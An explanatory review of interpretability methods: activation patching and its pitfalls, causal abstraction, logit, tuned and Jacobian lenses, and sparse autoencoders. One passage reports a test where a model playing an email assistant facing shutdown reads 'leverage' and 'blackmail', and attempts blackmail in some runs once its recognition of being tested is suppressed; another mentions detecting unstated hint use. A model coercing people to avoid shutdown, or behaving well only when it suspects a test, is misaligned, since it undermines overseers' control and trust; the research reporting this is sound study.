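*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output always equals x. The table shows what happens when x is 1 and the patches come from a run in which x is 3.

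| Change | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Ablate the first entry | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Ablate the third entry | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Steer the third entry by 2 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Steer the second entry by 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Patch the third entry | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Patch the first entry | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch along the diagonal between the first and second entries | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

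A probe could read x perfectly from the first entry of the activation vector, but the network doesn't use that entry. The network carries x to the output through the third entry, which ablation and patching both confirm. Steering the second entry also changes the output, even though that entry is zero for every input and so holds no information about x.

The last row is the most misleading. The diagonal is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the two runs differ along it by √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1, 0) to the activation. The runs differ along v because of the first entry, and the patch changes the output through the second. The network then behaves exactly as if x were 3, although the patch doesn't change the entry that the network uses.

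### Where interventions mislead in real models

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that steering a language model often requires adding a vector at least as long as the activation itself. This can move the activation outside its normal range and damage the text. When they steered a Llama model towards scientific testing methods, it repeated "the determination of the method for" over and over.

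Researchers trained a second model on a billion ordinary activations to learn what normal ones look like. After steering, they added noise to the activation and used the second model to remove it, which moved the activation back towards the normal range. The text became more fluent at the same steering strength, so some of the earlier loss of fluency came from abnormal activations rather than a badly chosen direction. An effect that appears only under very strong steering may be real but still reveal little about what the model does on ordinary text.

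Ablation can have the opposite problem, making a component seem unimportant when the model does use it. Makelov and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which later components that are normally inactive took over when researchers disabled an earlier one, so the output changed less than it otherwise would have. The same can happen if the model keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Patching can fail the same way the diagonal did. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes passages such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct completion is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses a signal for which name came first. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 0% means no change and 100% means the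 preference disappeared on average.

Replacing the entire activation of the neurons in one feed-forward layer had an effect of −8%, meaning it slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers then searched that layer for the single direction with the greatest effect and found one with 46.7%. One direction could have so much more effect than the whole layer partly because the layer's 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on anything later. The direction combined some of this disconnected activity, which differed between the two sentences, with a dormant part that hardly differed but could affect the output. When the researchers removed the disconnected part, the effect dropped to 13.5%.

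A direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Patching it had an effect of 140.7%, and the effect was still 127.5% after a similar removal. Other experiments tied the direction to the attention heads that choose the name. Patching can therefore find a representation that the model uses, but the change in output does not distinguish this case from the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is arbitrary in the toy network, since rotating its activation makes the diagonal look like the genuine route. In a transformer, however, the rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. They also argue that similar directions probably exist in every feed-forward layer between two components that exchange a signal, and they find it implausible that all of those layers represent the signal. The same mechanism could explain why researchers can edit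 a fact by changing weights in places where the model does not seem to store it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The name-order experiments test one variable, and causal abstraction extends the idea to a whole algorithm. It tests whether each step of the algorithm has a counterpart in the network that behaves the same way under intervention. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of inputs, where the answer is "yes" if the inputs match within both pairs or within neither. One possible algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (L) and whether the second does (R), then checks whether L equals R.

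For the input (a, a, b, c), L is true and R is false, so the algorithm's answer is "no". For (d, e, f, f), L is false. If we copy this value of L into the algorithm's first run, L and R are both false and the answer becomes "yes". To test the network, researchers copy the part of the activation that supposedly stores L from the network's run on the second input into its run on the first, and check whether its output also becomes "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

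To do this, researchers must first find where the activation stores L. A common method learns a rotation of the activation, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. This assumes that L lies along directions. Some representations might be non-linear, which seems to be a reason to allow any reversible map instead of only rotations.

Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, almost any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that the input can be recovered from every layer's activations and that some activation in every layer can produce each possible output. Roughly, the map can recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce an activation that the rest of the network turns into that output.

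Neural networks can learn such maps in practice. With a flexible map, an untrained network with random weights matched the algorithm in over 80% of swaps on the task above, and untrained language models matched it perfectly on the task of choosing the right name. Flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once a model had finished training.

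One of the flexible maps had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in its training data, so it had probably memorised the names it was trained on. Tests on new kinds of data can therefore catch some false matches, but Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how flexible a map may be. They suggest linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

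Restricting the maps to linear ones may not exclude much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained language model. But linear maps can still produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can combine unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that allow only rotation avoided some of these false matches but failed to find meaningful representations in harder tasks.

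### Evidence for "this activation encodes X"

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat every description of a network's parts as a hypothesis that needs validation. The evidence needed to support "this activation encodes X" should depend on what the speaker means by "encodes".

If the claim is only that X is readable, a probe can be enough. The probe should be as simple as possible and clearly outperform one trained on random labels. The test data should include cases that separate X from whatever usually accompanies it. For a lie probe, these could include honest role-play, in which the model says false things without lying. The claim then applies only to the layer, kind of probe and kind of text tested.

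To show that a model uses X, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Barez and colleagues propose a framework that requires three results. Removing the supposed representation should harm the relevant behaviour more than removing random parts of the same size (necessity). Keeping it while replacing everything else should preserve much of the behaviour (sufficiency). Changing it should have little effect on unrelated behaviours (specificity). The findings should also hold across paraphrases, random seeds and reasonable changes to the method's settings.

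Interventions can give misleading results, so their results still need checks. The altered activations should stay within the range that the model normally produces, and a patch should still have its effect after any part that later layers cannot read is removed. If removing X has no effect, the researcher should look for a second copy or a backup before concluding that the model doesn't use X.

Few claims will pass every test completely. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80% of the variation in that behaviour. Researchers can still make a useful claim from partial evidence if they report the size of each effect and the range of inputs they tested.

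## Reading each layer in the model's own vocabulary

A linear probe measures one concept, which the researcher has to choose and label in advance. A lens needs no labels because it uses the model's own vocabulary. The model applies its unembedding matrix W only to its last activation, but a lens applies W to an activation from an earlier layer, sometimes after correcting for the layers it skips.

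### Three lenses and one formula

The three best-known lenses all have the form

lens(hₖ) = softmax(W · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)).

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its unembedding. The matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ replace all the layers after layer k. The lenses differ only in how researchers choose Aₖ and bₖ.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the activation unchanged by setting Aₖ to the identity matrix and bₖ to zero. This works well in late layers, where the model has little left to add to the residual stream, but less well in earlier layers, where the model may store a concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding reads.

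The tuned lens corrects for this by training Aₖ and bₖ at each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the source of the spider experiment. It replaces the remaining layers with their average effect. If we nudge one entry of hₖ slightly, every entry of the final activation moves a little, and the Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. The J-lens sets bₖ to zero and Aₖ to

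Jₖ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t),

where t is the token whose activation we nudge and t′ is that token or any later one. The average runs over all such pairs in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. For Qwen2.5-7B, each Jₖ has 3,584 × 3,584 entries, or about 12.8 million.

A Jacobian from a single passage would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with its use of the concept in that passage. Averaging over many passages leaves mostly the general tendency. Including later tokens matters because a model often retrieves facts before it needs them. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026), who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but a likely one soon after. Nanda notes that versions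 of the J-lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

Each row of W·Jₖ is a direction for one token, and the token's score is roughly the dot product of that direction with the activation. The J-lens is therefore a set of linear probes, one for each token in the vocabulary, with weights that come from the model's own behaviour instead of from labelled examples.

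### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it is rewarded for using any clue about the answer, including clues the model has not yet used. In one question, the unstated middle step was Mars and the answer was red. The J-lens readout changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increased, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward.

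A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a is 1 when a passage is about Mars and 0 otherwise, q is 1 when it contains a colour question and 0 otherwise, and later layers add a × q to the score for "red". Out of 1,000 positions in the training text, ten are about Mars, two contain a colour question, and one does both. The best linear fit gives q a weight of about 0.47 towards "red", because half of the colour questions have that answer. The fitted lens therefore outputs "red" as soon as a colour question appears, before the model has multiplied a by q. The Jacobian instead measures how fast the score changes when only q changes. That rate is a, which averages only 0.01.

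In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from bₖ, which is the same for every input.

The Anthropic researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and large on rhymes, misspellings and foreign-language prompts. The tuned lens came last, but it predicted the model's output best at every depth, while the J-lens predicted it worst. The tuned lens is probably better for finding when a model's prediction settles, and the J-lens is better for finding intermediate steps.

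### From noise to the next word

The researchers numbered the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, so each number gives the layer's depth as a percentage. Up to about layer 38, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain words related to the meaning of the text or the task, and the same words often stay near the top for several tokens in a row. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the word the model is about to produce.

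In one experiment, researchers asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing it out. They read the activation at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". The first clear words were "arithmetic" and "math". Deeper layers gave "nine", the value of 3², and then "seven", the answer, along with "answer" and "equals". In the final layers, the top entry was "edly", which completes the word being copied. The model output only the sentence about the painting. The logit lens also showed "nine" and "seven" but did not show "arithmetic" or "math".

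The order of the steps is clearer in a longer calculation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 needs to compute 21, then 42, then 49. The number 21 reached the top of the readout around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, these numbers affected the answer at the same depths.

The noise in the first third could mean that the model has not yet formed concepts it could put into words, or that it has formed them but the J-lens can't read them. To find out whether something changes near layer 38, the researchers blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched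 abruptly to the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so the change near layer 38 seems to come from the model rather than the lens.

But the early layers also contain words that the J-lens misses. *R-lens* (2026) changes how the Jacobian is computed, treating some of the nonlinear steps as constant so that errors build up less on the way back to early layers. In one open model, the R-lens found "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens first found it in layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000. On most of the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept also hurt accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, so the R-lens directions matter more to those models' answers. The smallest models showed no improvement. At least part of the early noise therefore comes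 from the J-lens, although most of these early readings are facts about the current word, simpler than the assessments that appear later.

### Assessments in the middle layers

Some words in the middle layers describe a judgement that the text never states. The researchers gave a model a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and wrote "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it contained "safe" and "safely". Before its assistant training, the same model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The assistant training seems to have made the model assess the user's situation while still reading the message.

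In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. The readout contained "leverage" and fragments related to "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

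This suggests that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour, although the model still declined in the large majority of runs. Nanda has a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding words, and writing that it is in a test could affect what it does next.

### The J-space and what it can change

There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the activation, so with enough J-lens directions one could build almost any activation exactly. J-space contains only what a few of them can build. Its points have the form

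c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m, with every c ≥ 0 and m usually at most 25,

where each v is the J-lens direction for one token. To find the J-space part of an activation, the researchers add directions until they have the closest match that a small number can give. Whatever is left over is the non-J-space part.

In the middle layers, an activation typically uses about 25 of these directions before further ones add no more than random directions would. Together they account for less than 10% of the activation's variance. But these 25 words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words it had read at once across all the middle layers, and one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after it had read the first few, including ones it had not reached.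 The model was probably representing the category "animal", which the lens spread over many words.

To compare the J-space part of a concept with the rest, the researchers needed concept vectors that did not come from the lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then used 16 J-lens directions to split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

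Next they asked the model to think of an item from a category such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item that had not been among its ten most likely answers. The table shows how often the new item became one of its five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 88% |
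| J-space parts of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remaining parts of the concept vectors | 5% |

The remaining parts had a small effect, which disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. Those parts had apparently acted by causing later layers to write the concept into J-space.

Two features of the design favour J-space. The J-lens picks directions for their effect on words, so we should expect changes along them to be good at altering which word the model outputs. The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so equalising the sizes made it nearly four times larger relative to the rest. The experiment therefore shows that a change of a given size has much more effect inside J-space than outside it, but not that 6–7% of the variance accounts for 59% of the effect in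 an ordinary run.

In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer also amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space directions to later tokens. To test these heads, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added a J-lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", while it read the message. The model named the planted concept in 54% of trials. Disabling the top 1% of these heads lowered the rate to 9%, but changed the model's next-word prediction on ordinary text at only 5% of positions.

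### Silent reasoning

The J-lens was built around the task of saying a word, so reasoning with unspoken concepts is a better test. The researchers took 90 two-step questions like the spider one and built a vector for each middle step without using the lens. To build the vector for China, they averaged activations from prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the middle steps. The part of each vector in the J-space typically held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part for the same part of another country's or concept's vector gave the matching new answer in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the rest of the vector worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space values fixed.

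The model also uses J-space to plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the readout contained "fight", and the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had shaped the words leading up to it.

One swap can also change the answers to several different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps, 76 made the expected answer the model's top choice at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. The results varied widely across types of concept. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. The model may compute with small numbers outside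 J-space, or the lens directions for number words may not match the directions the model uses.

Nanda considered an objection like the earlier one about "spider" and "8", that the directions for France and Paris could share a general "Frenchness". He thinks this is unlikely because swapping the middle step and swapping the answer take effect at different depths. But in his own tests on an open Qwen model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

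### What the model can do without J-space

The researchers also suppressed J-space as a whole. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of middle layers, except those that matched the model's ten most likely next words. The aim was to interfere with reasoning while leaving the model able to produce language.

Even the heaviest version barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, or find an answer in a passage. But accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and performance at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from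 the text instead of holding them in its activations.

The paper describes the affected tasks as flexible and the others as automatic, but this distinction is not always easy to apply. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things the model does without J-space, yet trivia questions were among the tasks the model did much worse on without it. The researchers say they cannot predict whether a given task will need J-space.

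### What the other 93% seems to hold

Part of the answer is information the model uses about the text without naming it. Earlier examples were the language of a Spanish passage and the character count in a line. In another test, researchers showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens readout by several standard deviations. They also built a probe for Python code and removed its J-space part. The instruction moved this probe's reading by no more than about one standard deviation, while real Python code moved it by three to six. The model could put "Python" into J-space when told to, but outside J-space it still represented the code as JavaScript.

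The opposite also happened when past-tense sentences strongly activated a probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The word appeared when the researchers asked about the tense, but the model used the tense correctly in either case.

The researchers also checked features from sparse autoencoders and found that, excluding those that mainly trigger the next word, at most about 15% at any layer lined up with a few J-lens directions. The features furthest from J-space mostly tracked syntax and formatting, such as the variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

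This doesn't fully explain the 93%, because that figure is a share of the vectors for concepts such as sports and countries, and the researchers subtract the average for other concepts, which should remove most of the syntax. The rest could include associated facts, shades of meaning that no single token captures, or copies of the concept in a form that only certain parts of the model use. Some of it may also belong to the J-space part, because the lens directions are approximate. Nobody has yet sorted the rest into these categories.

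### A comparison with the brain

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared channel that many parts of the brain can use. The paper takes no position on whether a model has experiences. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's best-known version. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they call the finding a "landmark in consciousness research". They think J-space meets one of their two criteria for a conscious machine, making selected information available for flexible use, but they see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring.

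They also describe several differences. The brain sustains a thought through loops between regions, while a transformer passes each activation forward through its layers once and can loop only by producing more text. The theory predicts brain cells specialised for the workspace, but J-space shares its dimensions with everything else in the activation. The estimate of 25 active words exceeds the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, though the list experiments lowered the estimated number of separate ideas.

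Dehaene and Naccache had asked whether concepts enter J-space all at once, as the theory says they do in the brain. The researchers added the blended-country experiment after their first draft, and its results fit that prediction. Dehaene and Naccache also expected two tasks to interfere. When the model only calculated 3² − 2, the answer reached the top five of the readout in 95% of trials, compared with 72% when it also had to hold another concept. Holding two concepts without any calculation caused little interference. The resemblance to human attention is therefore only partial, but the evidence that the model uses J-space for reasoning doesn't depend on that resemblance.

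### Replications, limits and a newer lens

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens computed from only 25 passages. They also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous text, such as crossword clues or a line of verse without context. Pushing the activation away from these tokens made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. Nanda considers the J-lens good for suggesting hypotheses about a model but less useful for confirming them.

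A test in the comments on his review supports this. A reader used a public lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a simple classifier based on the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for counting the lens as better.

*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* tested the J-lens on a much smaller and older model and found that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers compared. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. This result is partly unsurprising, because the J-lens was also poor at predicting the output of Sonnet 4.5. But on GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens on a second measure, where the paper's author had expected it to do better. The J-lens may work only in larger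 models, and the Anthropic researchers have not established how J-space depends on model size.

The J-lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. The readout also leaves out how concepts relate to one another. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what has eight of what. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts and don't know whether these are noise or real content. For the same reasons, a harmful plan could be missing from the readout even while the model is carrying it out.

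The researchers tried to include longer words by averaging the model's activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. This "template lens" could read "blackmail" directly. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the J-lens could not do by swapping the first fragments of their names. But the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, much as the tuned lens does, because both learn from what the model is about to output.

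The J++ lens keeps the single-token vocabulary but is designed to reduce the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to tokens whose Jacobians distort the average. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, computed an average Jacobian for each cluster and combined these averages with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens method for computing Jacobians and filters out words that often appear in readouts without good reason. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. It is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens, but it still can't show a word that spans more than one token, such as "blackmail", as a single unit.

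## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations alone, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need researchers to choose a concept in advance, and unlike a lens, it isn't limited to concepts that have their own token. If the superposition hypothesis is roughly right, the few directions in each sum could be the features that the model combined. Researchers then have to work out what each direction stands for.

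### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder converts an activation h into a list of strengths z, one for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and allows none to be negative. In the standard version, training adjusts both matrices and both lists of offsets to reduce

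‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F),

where F is the number of features. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

The penalty uses the sum of the strengths as a substitute for the number of active features, which would be more natural to penalise. That number stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it gives training no signal about which way to adjust the strength. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

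Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where each activation has 3,584 numbers. Each SAE had 14,336 features, at most 64 of which could be active on any token. Its two matrices together held about 103 million weights.

Classical dictionary learning algorithms, which predate language models, search for the best combination of features separately for each activation, while an SAE's encoder computes the combination in one step. According to the Stanford AI Lab, early users said they preferred SAEs because they scale to very large datasets and because a stronger search might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The lab then scaled a classical algorithm to millions of samples and found that it matched SAEs on a variety of benchmarks, which weakens only the first reason.

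### An example with three features

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, and all offsets are zero. For h = (1.2, 1.6), the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0.

If the encoder keeps all three, the decoder outputs 1.2v₁ + 1.6v₂ + 2v₃ = (2.4, 3.2), which is twice the original activation. The directions overlap, so the encoder has counted the same content twice. If it keeps only the largest, the output is 2v₃ = (1.2, 1.6), which is exact.

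The combination 1.2v₁ + 1.6v₂ is also exact, so both descriptions have zero reconstruction error. The penalty is lower for v₃ alone, because its strength is 2.0, while the strengths of v₁ and v₂ add up to 2.8. But the penalty also pushes the remaining strength below its correct value, an error called shrinkage. With λ = 0.2 and only v₃ active at strength s, the loss is (2 − s)² + 0.2s, which is lowest at s = 1.9 instead of the correct 2.

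Suppose that the model made h = (1, 1) by adding v₁ and v₂. The dot products of h with v₁, v₂ and v₃ are 1, 1 and 1.4. Keeping only the largest gives 1.4v₃ = (0.84, 1.12). The squared error is 0.04 and the squared length of h is 2, so the SAE has accounted for 98% of its squared length with a feature that the model did not use.

### Rules for sparsity

The main types of SAE differ in how they decide which features stay active. The table follows the survey by Barez and colleagues.

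| Type | Features that stay active | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | All with a positive strength | Shrinkage |
| Gated | Those that a separate on/off gate lets through | λ still needs tuning |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each feature | Needs the most tuning |
| TopK | The k strongest on each token | Same limit for simple and complicated tokens |
| BatchTopK | The strongest across a batch of tokens, averaging k per token | Needs a separate threshold after training |

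TopK SAEs need no penalty on strengths, so they avoid shrinkage. Researchers commonly set k between 32 and 150. No type of SAE is best on every measure, and better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

All types of SAE can waste part of the dictionary on dead features, which almost never activate. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the features can be dead. One solution is to reinitialize them periodically, using activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

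### Naming features and testing the names

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without labels. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) describe a typical way to label them. For each feature, they collect passages that activate it, from weakly to strongly, and mark the tokens where it peaks. They also multiply the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, to see which words it makes more likely. They then give all this to a language model, which writes a short description of the feature.

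Researchers test a feature's description by giving it to a language model along with new passages and asking which ones should activate the feature. If the description is good, the model picks most of the passages that activate the feature and few of those that don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran such a test on every feature in two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each, using 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. One of the best descriptions was of a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes".

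Averaging over features can make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is, because a few features that nobody can describe may be active on a large share of tokens. The choice of test passages also matters. A feature for legal disputes and a feature for the word "court" would look alike if all the passages that don't activate them were recipes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and they treat a label based only on strongly activating examples as weak evidence. They ask for stronger evidence from near misses and counterexamples that separate the feature from similar ones.

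A high score for a feature's description doesn't show that the model learned the concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly, probably because a random network turns different tokens into different activations, which lets a feature track a word or part of one. Few of these features reappeared when the researchers trained another SAE, so comparing several SAEs exposed the problem.

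A name also says nothing about whether the model uses the feature, which again takes an intervention. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction mixes two changes, because it also deletes whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the difference between the new strengths z′ and the old ones:

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z).

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to today's tools

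In 2023 researchers showed that SAEs could find understandable features in small language models. In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers set its activation to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 around the same time.

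Even 34 million features did not cover everything Claude 3 Sonnet knew. The model could list all the London boroughs, but O'Neill and colleagues note that the Anthropic team found features for only about 60% of them.

Researchers can now study many open models without training their own dictionaries. Google has released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models, and similar collections exist for Llama and Qwen. Neuronpedia lets anyone type in a sentence and see which features activate. Anthropic is still developing the method. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents early work on "turn-averaged" SAEs.

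An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model but not how the next layer transforms it. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another. Lindsey and colleagues used this method when they replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method requires a lot of computation, about 3,844 hours on high-end H100 chips for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and is only approximate. When researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

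### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". This split is helpful, but others produce features that detect only particular words. In either case, the number of features in the dictionary is a poor measure of how many concepts the model has.

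Absorption is more troublesome because it makes a feature miss some of the inputs it should respond to. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the strengths add up to 2. The SAE can reduce its penalty by tilting the "short" direction to include the S direction. One feature of strength √2 ≈ 1.41 then gives the same reconstruction as the original two. The "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short", although the model still represents the first letter. A linear probe for the letter can reveal the missed words by responding where the feature does not.

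Training on more data can make absorption worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on a small model in which the absorption score rose from 0.11 with the smallest training set to 0.34 with the largest, while the average score for the features' descriptions improved only from 0.66 to 0.68.

Features can also stop activating when someone rewords the text. TopK keeps a fixed number of features, so a feature near the cut-off can drop out because another has become slightly stronger. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features with clear meanings, mostly rare ones, often failed to activate on paraphrases. So if a feature for medical emergencies is inactive, that isn't evidence that the model has detected no emergency.

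### The part that SAEs fail to rebuild

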